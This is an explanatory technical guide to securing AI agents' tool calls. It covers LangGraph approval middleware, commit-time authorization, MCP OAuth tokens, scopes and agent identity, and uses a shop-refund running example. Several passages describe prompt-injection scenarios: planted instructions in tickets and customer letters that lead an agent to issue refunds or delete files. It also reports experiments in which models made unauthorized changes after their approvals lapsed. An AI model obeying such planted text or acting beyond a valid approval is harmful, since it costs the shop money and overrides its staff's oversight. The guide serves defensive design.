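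A subgraph is a complete graph that serves as one step in a larger graph. The shop might build one for returns, with its own model and `ToolNode`. The wrapper is set separately on each `ToolNode`, so adding it to the main graph's `ToolNode` would not protect the subgraph's. The shop could create all its tool nodes through one function that always adds the gate, and run an automated test that sends a forbidden call through every subgraph.

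All of these checks run in the same program as the agent. Any other code in that program that holds the refund credential can issue refunds without passing through them. A gateway or the refund server sits outside the program, so it can check those calls too.

### Asking a person first

The shop may prefer to have Ana approve some refunds herself. LangGraph's `interrupt` function saves the state of the graph and waits, for days if necessary, until the application sends an answer. LangChain's *human in the loop* guide describes middleware that does this for the tools a developer lists. The reviewer has four options:

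- **Approve** runs the call unchanged.
- **Edit** runs it with different arguments.
- **Reject** blocks it and sends the model feedback.
- **Respond** sends the reviewer's text to the model as if the tool had returned it.

Ana should not use the last option to refuse a refund, because the model would treat her "no" as the output of a successful call and might tell the customer that the money was on its way.

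In the default mode, the middleware pauses before any tool in the model's message runs. It shows all the calls that need review and expects the decisions in the same order. In the newer per-call mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, each call has its own question and ID, which makes it harder to attach a decision to the wrong call. But calls that need no review run immediately, so an email announcing the refund could go out while Ana is still deciding whether to approve the refund. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that an approval pause in LangGraph 1.2.7 and four other frameworks stopped only its own branch, while parallel actions continued.

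#### A rejected call can still run

A developer can add a `when` condition so that only some calls need review. The middleware evaluates this condition again when the run resumes. If the condition no longer applies, the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer and the tool runs, even if the reviewer rejected the call.

Suppose the shop reviews refunds above 50 dollars, and Ana is looking at one for 80 dollars. While she decides, a manager raises the threshold to 100. Ana rejects the refund, but it goes ahead because 80 dollars is no longer above the threshold. The condition for review should therefore depend only on the call's arguments and on values that stay fixed until the run ends.

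#### Code before the pause runs again

When a run resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from its first line. A node that pays a refund and then asks for approval would pay it once before asking and again after the answer. If a node calls a subgraph as a function and a node inside the subgraph is interrupted, both nodes restart from the beginning.

LangChain recommends putting such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node. This is sound advice, but it can make a graph clumsier. In a LangChain forum post, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Setu describes splitting nodes in two to keep code from re-running, and asks for a supported way to detect a resumed run. LangGraph sets an internal flag when a run resumes, but it also sets the flag when it retries a node after an error.

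Restarting a node can also attach an approval to the wrong action. If one node asks several questions, LangGraph matches the answers to them by position. For example, if a node asks about each refund in a pending list and the list changes before the node restarts, Ana's approval of the first refund could apply to whichever refund is now first. Per-call middleware avoids this by matching answers by ID.

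Sending several answers together causes a different problem. If one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their questions still appear open, and answering those questions again would run the tools twice. An idempotency key protects against a double payment only if it stays the same when the call repeats. The application could derive the key from the thread ID and the call's ID, which are both the same on the second run. A random key generated inside the refund function would not help because it would be new each time.

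The gate and the approval step work well together if the gate comes later in the middleware list. Ana reviews the call first, and the gate then checks whatever she approved, including any changes she made. Even if she approves the 480-dollar refund, the gate still applies the shop's limit. With this order, Ana will sometimes review a call that the gate then blocks.

### When an approval is out of date

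Ana might approve an 80-dollar refund at 10:00 for two items a customer is returning. At 10:05, the customer might then decide to keep one. If the run resumes at 10:10, the agent still has Ana's approval, but the facts it was based on have changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover. One installation dialog, for example, showed a command but hid its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, a user could approve a script by name, and OpenClaw would still run it after someone had rewritten it. Vendors have fixed all 17. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories, but the rules admitted only failures of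 this kind, and 13 of the 17 came from OpenClaw. The collection therefore doesn't show how common such failures are.

#### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro's proposed rule, commit-time authorization, applies at the moment when an action takes effect. At that moment, at least one complete justification must satisfy all of these conditions:

| Condition | In the shop |
|---|---|
| The approval is still in force and names this exact action | Ana has not withdrawn her approval of the refund |
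| The facts behind the approval are still true | The order has not changed since she approved it |
| Any earlier steps are complete | The warehouse has received the return |
| The request matches what the approval covers | The order, amount and destination are the same |
| This route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the run |

In symbols, where J is a justification:

```
authorized now  ⇔  there is a J such that
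                   live(J) and current(J) and ready(J) and bound(J) and eligible(J)
```

A single justification has to meet every condition. Suppose Ana approves the refund at version 7 of the order. The order then changes to version 8, and her supervisor approves the refund at that version but later withdraws the approval. A check that tests each condition separately could find that Ana's approval is in force and that the supervisor's refers to version 8, and so allow the refund even though no approval in force covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by giving each justification an identifier and requiring all its parts to carry it.

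If Ana withdraws her approval while the supervisor's is still valid, the rule also lets the agent go ahead with the refund on the supervisor's approval alone.

#### Why a check before the tool is not enough

A gate in LangChain can run these checks just before it calls the tool, but an approval could still lapse in the milliseconds before a change, such as a payment, goes through. Santos-Grueiro therefore has the service that makes the change repeat the checks in the same database transaction, so that the checks and the change either both succeed or both fail.

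The check is harder to add when one service stores approvals and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro tested several methods on a LangGraph workflow with separate approval and ticket services. In the main test cases, only the approval changed, so checking the ticket's version missed every withdrawn approval. Checking both services again just before the write caught approvals that had already lapsed, but missed those that lapsed between the check and the write.

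A reservation, which is a short-lived permission for one exact action, stopped both. The approval service refuses to issue one if the approval no longer exists, and the ticket service uses it up in the same transaction as the change. An issued reservation remains valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the original approval. A shorter time limit reduces that risk but leaves less time to complete the action. In a test with a limit of 100 milliseconds and sixteen simultaneous workers in one client program, almost no reservation lasted long enough, because the client was slow. Giving each worker its own process raised completion to about 96%.

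#### Results with LangChain

To test LangChain, Santos-Grueiro put a gate called CommitGate in the `wrap_tool_call` hook and a second check in a separate ticket service. LangChain's approval middleware ran unchanged. In 12 scripted cases, LangChain on its own made 14 changes, eight of them without valid authority. With the two checks, no unauthorized change went through. The gate refused six attempts, and the ticket service refused three more. One of those three came from code that called the tool directly, bypassing the hook. For another, someone withdrew the approval after the gate had checked it.

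Five models then chose their own tools on similar tasks, and the experimenters changed the facts or the approval while the agent was waiting. LangChain without CommitGate made 28 unauthorized changes in 23 runs, and CommitGate refused all 28 in the matching runs. The models could not have prevented these changes, because LangChain ran the approved call without giving them another turn.

These results show that the checks work with LangChain's ordinary code, but not that the rules were right, since the gate and the scoring both relied on Santos-Grueiro's policy. That policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so even a change to a field that the agent had never read led to a refusal. In five runs, there was no outside change, but the model asked for two changes to one ticket in the same message, and the first made the approval for the second out of date. LangChain applied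 the second change in all five runs, whereas CommitGate refused it. Anyone who wanted both changes to succeed would have to tie each approval only to the fields that matter.

Warning the agent helps, but not reliably. In another experiment, five models were instructed to act only while their approval was valid, and the approval or a related fact then changed in 36 runs per model. The numbers below show how many runs ended with an unauthorized change. Claude Fable 5 is missing because its provider refused many of the requests.

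| Model | No warning | Warning | Could query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

A tool for querying the status made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always used it. Most of Qwen's failures after a warning happened because it had sent the change before the warning could arrive.

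The added delay is small. CommitGate took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler check with the same rules, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds in total. Writing the rules is likely to be a bigger burden, because somebody has to identify every fact an approval depends on, and the gate won't check any fact they leave out.

Other frameworks vary in what an approval covers. Santos-Grueiro reports that version 1.47.0 of OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, runs every pending action once the user confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK 0.23.1 looks up the approval decision when the tool runs and ties it to the call's ID and a fingerprint of its arguments. This protects against changed arguments, but it doesn't detect that a customer has since decided to keep an item.

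The shop could get most of the benefit without adopting CommitGate. Its application would save each approval with the tool's name, the exact arguments, the version of the order, the approver and an expiry time. The gate would compare these with the call just before running it, and the refund server would repeat the comparison when it paid the refund. If an outside company ran the refund server and could not make the second comparison, a short gap would remain between the gate's check and the payment.

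## How MCP clients obtain and use access tokens

To repeat the gate's checks, the shop's refund server has to establish who sent a request and what that caller may do. Remote MCP servers can use access tokens for this. Most of MCP's authorization rules cover how a client gets a token for the intended server and keeps it from reaching other servers.

### Servers with and without tokens

*Authorization*, the main page of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules, makes authorization optional, so a server that runs its tools for anyone who connects still complies. A server that uses authorization over HTTP "should" follow the OAuth process described below. In such specifications, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, unlike "must".

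Many MCP servers run on the user's machine. The host starts the server as a process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). These servers should take credentials from their environment, such as an API key in an environment variable, rather than use the OAuth process. The client sends no token for the server to check, and the key gives the same permissions for every task. The shop is better off with a remote server, because if Ana's laptop ran the refund server this way with the shop's payment key, any program that could read the key could issue refunds of any size the key allowed.

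### How the client gets a token

Suppose the refund server is at `https://refunds.shop.example/mcp`, and the shop's login system, at `https://login.shop.example`, is the authorization server.

#### The first request

The client starts by sending a request without a token. The server refuses it with HTTP status 401 and a header that shows the client where to look next:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
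WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://refunds.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="refunds:read"
```

The client fetches the document at the `resource_metadata` address. That document must list at least one authorization server. If the header gives no address, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) has the client try two standard locations, first the one that includes the server's path (`/mcp` here) and then the one at the site's root.

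The client then fetches the authorization server's metadata, which contains the addresses for logging in and requesting tokens. The metadata also includes the server's identifier, `issuer`, which must be identical to the identifier the client used to find the metadata. Without this requirement, an attacker's site could publish metadata under the name of a legitimate authorization server.

The client follows these addresses before it has any reason to trust the MCP server that supplied them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server could supply an address inside the client's network, such as the address where a cloud provider's machines get their credentials. If the shop's agent runs in the cloud, its client should refuse private addresses, including any that a redirect points to.

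#### Registering the client

The authorization server also has to identify the application that wants access. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives four methods, in order of preference:

1. The client uses an ID that somebody registered in advance.
2. The client uses the address of a published metadata document as its ID.
3. The client registers itself through an endpoint on the authorization server. This is dynamic client registration, which MCP deprecated in July 2026.
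4. The user types in the client's details.

The shop controls both the agent and the login system, so it can register the agent in advance. The metadata document is for companies that have had no contact. Suppose Ana's agent also stores return labels with an outside file service that has its own MCP server. The shop would publish a document like this one:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.shop.example/oauth/client.json",
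  "client_name": "Shop support agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://agent.shop.example/oauth/callback"]
}
```

The file service's authorization server fetches the document and checks that `client_id` exactly matches the document's address. It then sends the login result only to a redirect address on the list. The agent's identity therefore depends on the shop's control of its web domain.

This works less well for applications on a user's machine, which often receive the login result at a `localhost` address. A malicious program on that machine could present the genuine application's document and listen on a local port. The user would see the genuine application's name. Authorization servers must display the hostname of the redirect address, but it would be `localhost` for both programs.

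Registered credentials work only with the authorization server that issued them. The client must store them under that server's issuer identifier and must not try them with other servers. A client ID based on a metadata document works with any authorization server that supports such documents.

#### Logging in

The client opens a browser so Ana can log in and approve the request. An optional extension, enterprise-managed authorization, is for companies that want to control access centrally.

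The browser doesn't bring back the token itself. It brings back an authorization code, which the client then exchanges for a token. Someone who intercepted the code could try to exchange it first, and MCP clients must use a method called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) to prevent this. The client generates a random secret, the verifier, and derives a challenge from it:

```
challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))
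```

The login request contains the challenge but not the verifier. The client sends the verifier when it exchanges the code, and the authorization server checks that the two match. An attacker who intercepts the code cannot use it without the verifier. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to stop if the authorization server's metadata does not list support for PKCE.

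In both the login request and the later token request, the client sends the refund server's address in the `resource` parameter to request a token whose audience is that server. Clients must send the parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it. The refund server must reject any token unless it can establish that the token was intended for it.

#### Checking who issued the code

An agent may use many authorization servers, and an attacker could control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the client is tricked into sending the attacker an authorization code that an honest server issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the verifier along with the code.

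The client therefore records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. The authorization server should include its own identifier, `iss`, in the reply. If it does, the client must check that `iss` exactly matches the recorded issuer before sending the authorization code anywhere. The client must also reject a reply without `iss` if the server's metadata lists `iss` as supported. Otherwise, the client can accept the reply, so honest servers that omit `iss` remain exposed to mix-up attacks. MCP's maintainers expect to make `iss` mandatory in a later version.

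#### Using the token

Once the client has exchanged the code for a token, it repeats its original request with the token in the `Authorization` header. Every later request needs the token too. The client must not put the token in a URL query string, where it could easily end up in logs.

The server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and names the server as its audience. It returns 401 if any check fails. If the token is valid but lacks a necessary scope, the server should return 403.

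Access tokens should expire quickly in case somebody steals one. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client uses to get new access tokens without another login.

Scopes are too coarse to limit amounts or destinations, so the server still needs its own rules for them. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on the token's scopes alone as a common mistake.

### Why a server must not forward the token

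The refund server probably pays refunds by calling a payment company's API. The Model Context Protocol forbids the server from forwarding Ana's token with that call, so the server must get a separate token from the payment company's authorization server.

If the payment company accepted Ana's token, anyone who held it could call the payment company directly and bypass the refund server's 200-dollar limit. The payment company might also log the wrong caller for a request, because the refund server would be presenting Ana's token.

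A separate token doesn't remove every risk, because the refund server now has its own authority at the payment company and could become a confused deputy. *Security Best Practices* describes such an attack on MCP servers that use one fixed client ID with an outside service but let their own clients register dynamically:

1. Ana approves the MCP server's access to the outside service. The service stores a cookie in her browser so that it won't have to ask again.
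2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, using a redirect address under the attacker's control, and sends Ana a login link.
3. Ana opens the link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
4. The MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that acts as Ana.

The outside service can't distinguish the attacker's client from the genuine one because it receives the same fixed ID for both. The MCP server must therefore show its own consent page for each new client before it sends the user to the outside service.

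### Scopes that accumulate

A client should request only the scopes it needs, starting with those listed in the server's 401 response. If the response lists none, the client requests every scope in the server's published `scopes_supported` list.

That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but a server could put every scope on it. *Security Best Practices* calls this a mistake. It defends the client's fallback on the grounds that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs and that the user can decide on the consent page. The consent page protects users only if they read it.

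#### A worked example

A client that needs more permission later goes through step-up authorization. The server answers 403 and names the scopes that the operation requires. The client then requests a new token for

```
scopes requested before ∪ scopes named in the 403 reply
```

where ∪ means everything in either set. Here is how this could go with the file service:

| Ana's agent tries to | Server's reply | Scopes in the token afterwards |
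|---|---|---|
| Read a return label | 401, needs `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Save a corrected label | 403, needs `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Delete a duplicate label | 403, needs `files:delete` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete` |
| Read a letter from the next customer | Success | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete` |

Requesting the union lets the server list only the scopes for the current operation, without tracking what the client already has. If the client requested just `files:write`, it could lose the ability to read and have to request that again. Ana might then see a consent page every time the agent switched between reading and writing.

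The Model Context Protocol procedure has no step for giving up scopes. In the last row, the agent only needs to read, yet its token also permits deletion. If the customer's letter contains a planted instruction to delete the whole folder and the agent follows it, the file service will accept the call. With the token from the first row, the same call would lead to a 403 reply and probably a question to Ana.

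The refund server has the same problem. After its first refund of the morning, the agent reads every later ticket with a token that includes `refunds:write`.

The formula also uses the scopes that the client *requested*, which may be more than the user granted. If Ana refuses `files:delete`, a client that follows the formula literally will ask for it again the next time it needs some other scope. *Security Best Practices* advises clients to remember recent refusals, but only to avoid repeating a failed request.

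#### Remedies

The client could keep a separate token for each task. It would start each ticket with `files:read`, add scopes for that ticket alone and discard the token at the end. MCP's authorization documents don't describe this method, but they allow a client to handle a scope error in another appropriate way. Ordinary code would have to choose the token, because the model might pick the broadest one after reading a prompt injection.

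This helps only if somebody makes a fresh decision about the dangerous scope. If the authorization server has stored Ana's earlier approval of `files:delete`, it may issue a new token without asking her. A planted instruction would then cause a 403 reply, an automatic step-up and a deletion. If the server asks every time, Ana has to deal with more consent pages.

A reasonable compromise is to separate only the scopes that can do serious damage. The agent could use one token for reading and writing all day and request a token with `files:delete` for a single operation. OAuth also lets a client request fewer scopes when it refreshes a token, which would be an easy way to drop a permission after use. The refresh token still carries the wider grant, so this protects against a misled model or a stolen access token but not against a compromised client.

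Servers influence how fast scopes accumulate. *Security Best Practices* recommends that a server name the scopes for the current operation along with related ones often used with it, to reduce the number of consent pages. Grouping read and write scopes this way seems fine, but the file service should leave out deletion.

The specification also lets a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, which can make scopes somewhat more precise. The refund server could accept `refunds:write` for up to 200 dollars and require `refunds:large` above that. If the login system issued the second scope only to supervisors, the 480-dollar call would fail, and so would the step-up. This would put Ana's limit into the token system, although the refund server would still have to compare the amounts. An unusual destination would need a similar rule.

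### State handles after the end of sessions

Before July 2026, a server could assign a client a session ID, which the client sent back in a header. The server could store data under that ID, such as a half-finished refund. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed removing sessions because applications used them inconsistently. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one for as long as they were running. A server's author couldn't predict whether stored data would disappear before the next call or be shared between unrelated conversations.

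A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a handle, such as `draft_7Qx2`, in a tool result. The model passes it in later calls as an argument with no special meaning in the protocol. Handles therefore appear in chat logs, copied text and the prompts of other agents. Alexander argues that this increases exposure but is not a new kind of weakness. MCP's Python SDK, for example, looked up a session by its ID without checking that the caller was the user who had opened it.

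Suppose a supervisor's agent prepares a 600-dollar refund and its handle ends up in a ticket that Ana's agent reads. If the refund server accepts the handle as proof of permission, Ana's agent can complete the refund. *Security Best Practices* recommends storing the data under both the user and the handle, with the user taken from the verified token:

```python
def confirm_refund(draft_id, token):
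    user = user_from_verified_token(token)
    draft = drafts.get((user, draft_id))
    if draft is None:
        raise ToolError("No such draft, or it has expired.")
    check_refund_policy(user, draft)
    return pay(draft)
```

Ana's agent can't find the supervisor's draft this way, even with the correct handle. The policy check is still necessary because one of Ana's own drafts could exceed her limit.

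Storing drafts by user doesn't separate Ana's own tasks, so a planted instruction could still refer to another of her drafts. It also prevents her from passing a draft to a colleague, although Alexander presents easier sharing as an advantage of handles. To allow sharing, the shop would have to keep a list of who may use each draft and check the caller against it.

If a server doesn't authenticate its callers, anyone who has a handle can use it. Alexander recommends giving handles a limited lifetime and at least 128 bits of secure randomness, which makes them practically impossible to guess. Neither measure protects a handle that someone has copied.

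The change affects few existing servers. Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP repositories, in which 90% did not use the session ID in their own code, 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied authentication data to it.

### Five versions in twenty months

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the authorization rules through the first four versions of MCP. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) covers the fifth version.

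| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth 2.1 for authorization over HTTP; clients must use PKCE; dynamic registration recommended |
| 2025-06-18 | Servers publish the location of their authorization server; `resource` parameter and audience checks required |
| 2025-11-25 | Client metadata documents preferred to dynamic registration |
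| 2026-07-28 | Sessions removed; clients must check `iss` when present; credentials tied to their issuer; dynamic registration deprecated |

Authorization was already optional in the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Zhou and colleagues think the fast pace of change helps explain why many servers do not yet follow the rules. Developers seem to have built enough to make login work and left some security checks for later.

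### How real servers measured up

In a May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected systems, to look for MCP servers. They found 28,715 candidates and sent each one an MCP greeting. Of these, 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. A manual check of 100 found one mistake.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
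| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

When the team examined a random selection of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database that let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. The 40.55% figure therefore does not measure the share of servers exposing private data. The searches could also miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks, so the shares describe only publicly indexed servers.

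#### The 119 servers tested for flaws

The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The flaws fell into four groups:

| Group | Servers affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | 115 (96.6%) | Anyone can register a client with any redirect address |
| Clients on users' devices | 102 (85.7%) | The server accepts a login without PKCE |
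| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | 34 (28.6%) | The server accepts a redirect address that the client never registered |
| Logins passed on to another service | 18 (15.1%) | The first login uses PKCE but the second doesn't |

The team's choice of servers explains much of the result. The team considered only the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, because testing the others would have meant registering by hand. It then removed duplicates, servers that didn't work and 316 with strict company access controls. The remaining 119 are about 5% of the full set of OAuth servers and probably underrepresent the best-protected ones.

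All but five of the 119 servers had the flaw in the table's first row, an open registration endpoint that accepts any redirect address. A server without dynamic registration can't have that flaw, so the finding that every server was flawed doesn't necessarily apply to the other 1,310 OAuth servers. Weak PKCE enforcement, which affected 81 of the 119, is more likely to occur in those servers too, because it doesn't depend on how a client registers.

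The flaws also vary in seriousness. To exploit open registration, an attacker must get a user to open a link and approve access. On 72 servers, the consent page made this easier by not showing where the login result would be sent. In controlled tests on its own accounts, the team showed that some combinations of flaws could lead to a full account takeover. Nine of the vulnerabilities have received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for security flaws.

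The study predates the July 2026 version, and no comparable count since then is available. Repeating it would require a different way to find servers, because that version removed the greeting and session header that the searches relied on. Deprecating dynamic registration should eventually reduce the most common flaw, but MCP keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, and servers already online won't change until their operators update them.

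Although clients must use PKCE, an attacker can write a login request by hand and leave out the challenge. The authorization server therefore has to refuse such requests, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. The shop can test its login system by checking that it rejects both a request with no challenge and one that uses the weaker `plain` method, which sends the verifier without hashing it.

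## Who is calling: user, application and agent identity in MCP

A login system that passes both tests makes tokens harder to steal, so a valid token is more trustworthy. But the token still doesn't show the refund server which task Ana's agent is working on or whether she asked for the refund.

### Four identities in one request

A refund request involves Ana, the client application, one run of the agent and the refund server. A run is a single execution of the agent on one task, and Ana may have several going at once. MCP offers a way to authenticate Ana, the application and the server, but not the run.

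| Identity | What MCP can authenticate | What the sender only reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Ana's login, through the authorization server | Any user name in a tool's arguments | Evidence that she asked for this refund |
| Client application | The client ID, if the application can keep a key or secret | `clientInfo`, a name and version | Proof that a program on a user's machine is genuine |
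| Agent run | Nothing | Any run ID that the application adds | A standard identifier for the run or its task |
| MCP server | Control of its web address | `serverInfo`, a name and version | Evidence that its operator is honest |

The client ID is weaker evidence for some applications than for others. An application on the shop's own servers can keep a private key and use it to prove its identity whenever it requests a token. An application on a laptop usually can't, because anyone with a copy of the application could extract the key, so it sends only its client ID, which is public.

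Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes `clientInfo` and `serverInfo` as unverified and intended for display, logging and debugging. Neither should influence a security decision, since an attacker's program can send the same name and version as Ana's agent, and a malicious server can call itself "Shop refunds". The client should recognize the refund server by its address, because the HTTPS certificate shows that whoever answers controls `refunds.shop.example`. The shop's policy should therefore list trusted servers by address.

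The protocol has no field that identifies the run. Every request must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and `clientInfo` is optional. The connection doesn't identify it either, because clients may send requests from unrelated tasks over the same connection.

### What Ana's token shows

Suppose Ana has two runs open. In the first, she has asked for the 80-dollar refund on order 1042. In the second, she has asked only for a summary of the morning's tickets, but one of them contains a planted instruction to refund 150 dollars on order 1077 to the original payer. The application keeps one token for the refund server and uses it in both runs. Decoded, the token might contain:

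```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example/mcp",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

`iss` is the login system that issued the token, `sub` is the user, `aud` is the intended recipient and `exp` is the expiry time. From the token, the refund server can verify that the shop's support agent is calling with Ana's permission and that both amounts are within her limit. It can't verify that she asked for the first refund but not the second. The payment company may have even less information, because the refund server calls it with a separate token.

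The application could add a run ID to each request's metadata, where MCP allows custom fields. MCP also reserves a field called `traceparent` for a standard tracing ID that links requests belonging to the same piece of work. Either would help the shop reconstruct events after a bad refund. But the client writes these values, so a compromised client could copy the first run's ID into the second run's request.

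A run ID inside the token would be harder to forge, because the authorization server signs the token. The shop could issue a separate token for each run and leave `refunds:write` out of the summary run's token. MCP doesn't define a run ID for tokens, so the login system and the refund server would have to agree on one themselves. The login system would also depend on the application's ordinary code to request the right token for each run.

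Whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed is still an open question in standards work. NIST, the US standards agency, asked the public about it in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew over 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

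### Whose authority the agent uses

The shop can let the agent use Ana's permission, give it permission of its own, or have each request identify both of them.

| | Ana's permission | The agent's own permission | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Work that Ana starts and supervises | Scheduled work with nobody present | Supervised work where the agent needs tighter limits than the user |
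| The audit log shows | Ana and the application | The agent, but not who asked | Ana and the agent |
| The shop can end access by | Disabling Ana's account or the application's access | Disabling the agent's credential | Doing either |

With Ana's permission, the refund server can apply her 200-dollar limit. But the log attributes the agent's actions to her, so a refund caused by a planted instruction looks the same there as one she requested. A job that runs under her account will also fail when she leaves the shop.

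An agent with its own permissions keeps working no matter which employee leaves. But if Ana and her supervisor both used such an agent, the refund server would receive the same identity for both. The agent would need permission to issue the supervisor's 1,000-dollar refunds, so only the application could stop Ana from exceeding her own lower limit. Sending her user ID as a tool argument wouldn't fix this, because the refund server couldn't verify it.

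If the request identifies both, the server can allow only what both may do:

```
allowed = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do
```

where ∩ means whatever is in both sets. If Ana may refund 200 dollars and the agent 100, the agent can refund up to 100 dollars for her. Somebody has to write this rule, because a server could accept a token with two identities and check only one.

MCP's ordinary login covers supervised work. MCP also has two official extensions, one for companies that want to control employees' access centrally and one for software that runs unattended. Both are optional, and according to Model Context Protocol, clients never turn them on by default.

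### Enterprise-managed authorization

Ordinarily, each employee approves each server. A new employee may have to approve dozens, and the company can't easily apply one policy to all of them. An employee could also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced on June 18 that an extension for these problems was stable. The extension moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to log in to their work applications.

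The agent still acts with Ana's permission, but the shop decides whether to grant it.

#### From login to access token

The extension is most useful where two organizations are involved, as with the outside file service that stores return labels. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the guide to the extension, sets out the process:

1. Ana logs in to the agent application through the shop's identity provider. The application receives an ID token, a signed statement of who logged in.
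2. The application asks the identity provider for access to the file service. The provider checks the shop's policy, which may depend on Ana's role or the groups she belongs to. If the policy allows access, the provider returns a signed assertion called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant).
3. The application sends the ID-JAG to the file service's authorization server, which checks it and returns an access token.
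4. The application uses that token with the file service's MCP server in the usual way.

Ana never sees the file service's consent page. The main parts of the request in step 2 look like this:

```
requested_token_type = (the code for an ID-JAG)
subject_token        = (Ana's ID token)
audience             = https://login.files.example
resource             = https://files.example/mcp
scope                = files:read
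```

`audience` identifies the authorization server that will receive the ID-JAG, and `resource` identifies the MCP server that will receive the access token. WorkOS, which sells login software, says the most common early mistake is confusing the two.

The application can't send Ana's ID token to the file service, because that token is meant for the application she logged in to. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) therefore defines a separate assertion whose audience is the other organization's authorization server. The assertion must identify the user and the client application and include an expiry time and a unique ID, but none of the required fields describe the agent's run.

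The file service keeps control of its own tokens. Both the identity provider and the MCP authorization server can apply a policy, as Tabata and Obuchi (2026) explain in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*. If the shop approves reading and writing, the file service can still issue a token for reading only.

#### Matching the assertion to an account

The file service must identify the shop and user an assertion refers to, and a mistake could let one company's staff into another's files. In Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth*, a guide for companies whose servers connect to its assistant Claude, the authorization server compares the whole issuer address with the one the customer registered. Claude can issue assertions itself, in a feature still in beta. Its issuer addresses for different customers differ only at the end, so a server that compared only the host name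 would accept users from any of those customers.

Email addresses need similar care. An attacker could open a company account at the file service, register an identity provider they control, and use it to sign an assertion containing Ana's email address. If the file service searched all its customers' accounts for that address, it could issue the attacker a token for Ana's files.

The extension's guide recommends identifying users mainly by the stable ID in the assertion and using email to find accounts that existed before the company adopted the extension. However, the user IDs in Claude's assertions don't match the ones that the service receives through the company's ordinary login, so the service has to look users up by email. Anthropic tells services to search only within the customer account that the assertion belongs to, and to accept the address only if they have verified it or the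 customer has verified its email domain.

Each assertion should work only once. The authorization server stores the assertion's unique ID until the assertion expires, and it must reject the request if it can't check whether that ID has already been used.

#### Removing access

Revocation at the identity provider is immediate only for new tokens, although the extension's guide describes it as immediate. Access tokens that a server has already issued stay valid until they expire, as Anthropic's guide explains. If Ana's token for the file service lasts from 10:00 to 11:00 and the shop disables her account at 10:05, a program that holds the token could keep using it for another 55 minutes.

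The file service could shorten this gap by issuing tokens that last only a few minutes. Ana wouldn't notice, because the application can get a new assertion and exchange it without asking her. The authorization server should not issue a refresh token in this process, because it would let the application get new access tokens without returning to the identity provider. Claude doesn't use refresh tokens here.

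#### What the policy leaves open

The extension determines which servers an employee's client may reach and with which scopes. It doesn't check individual calls, as InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* stresses. If the shop used it for the refund server, the identity provider would approve Ana's access because refunds are part of her job. The attacker's request for a 480-dollar refund would carry a valid token, so the refund server would need its own rule to block it.

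Removing the consent page also removes a chance for Ana to object. Ordinarily, if an agent followed a planted instruction to delete files, the file service might ask her to approve `files:delete`. With the extension, a client could get that scope from the identity provider without her involvement. The shop should therefore leave `files:delete` out of the agent's policy unless the agent needs it. A careful central policy may still protect the shop better than a consent page that users approve without reading.

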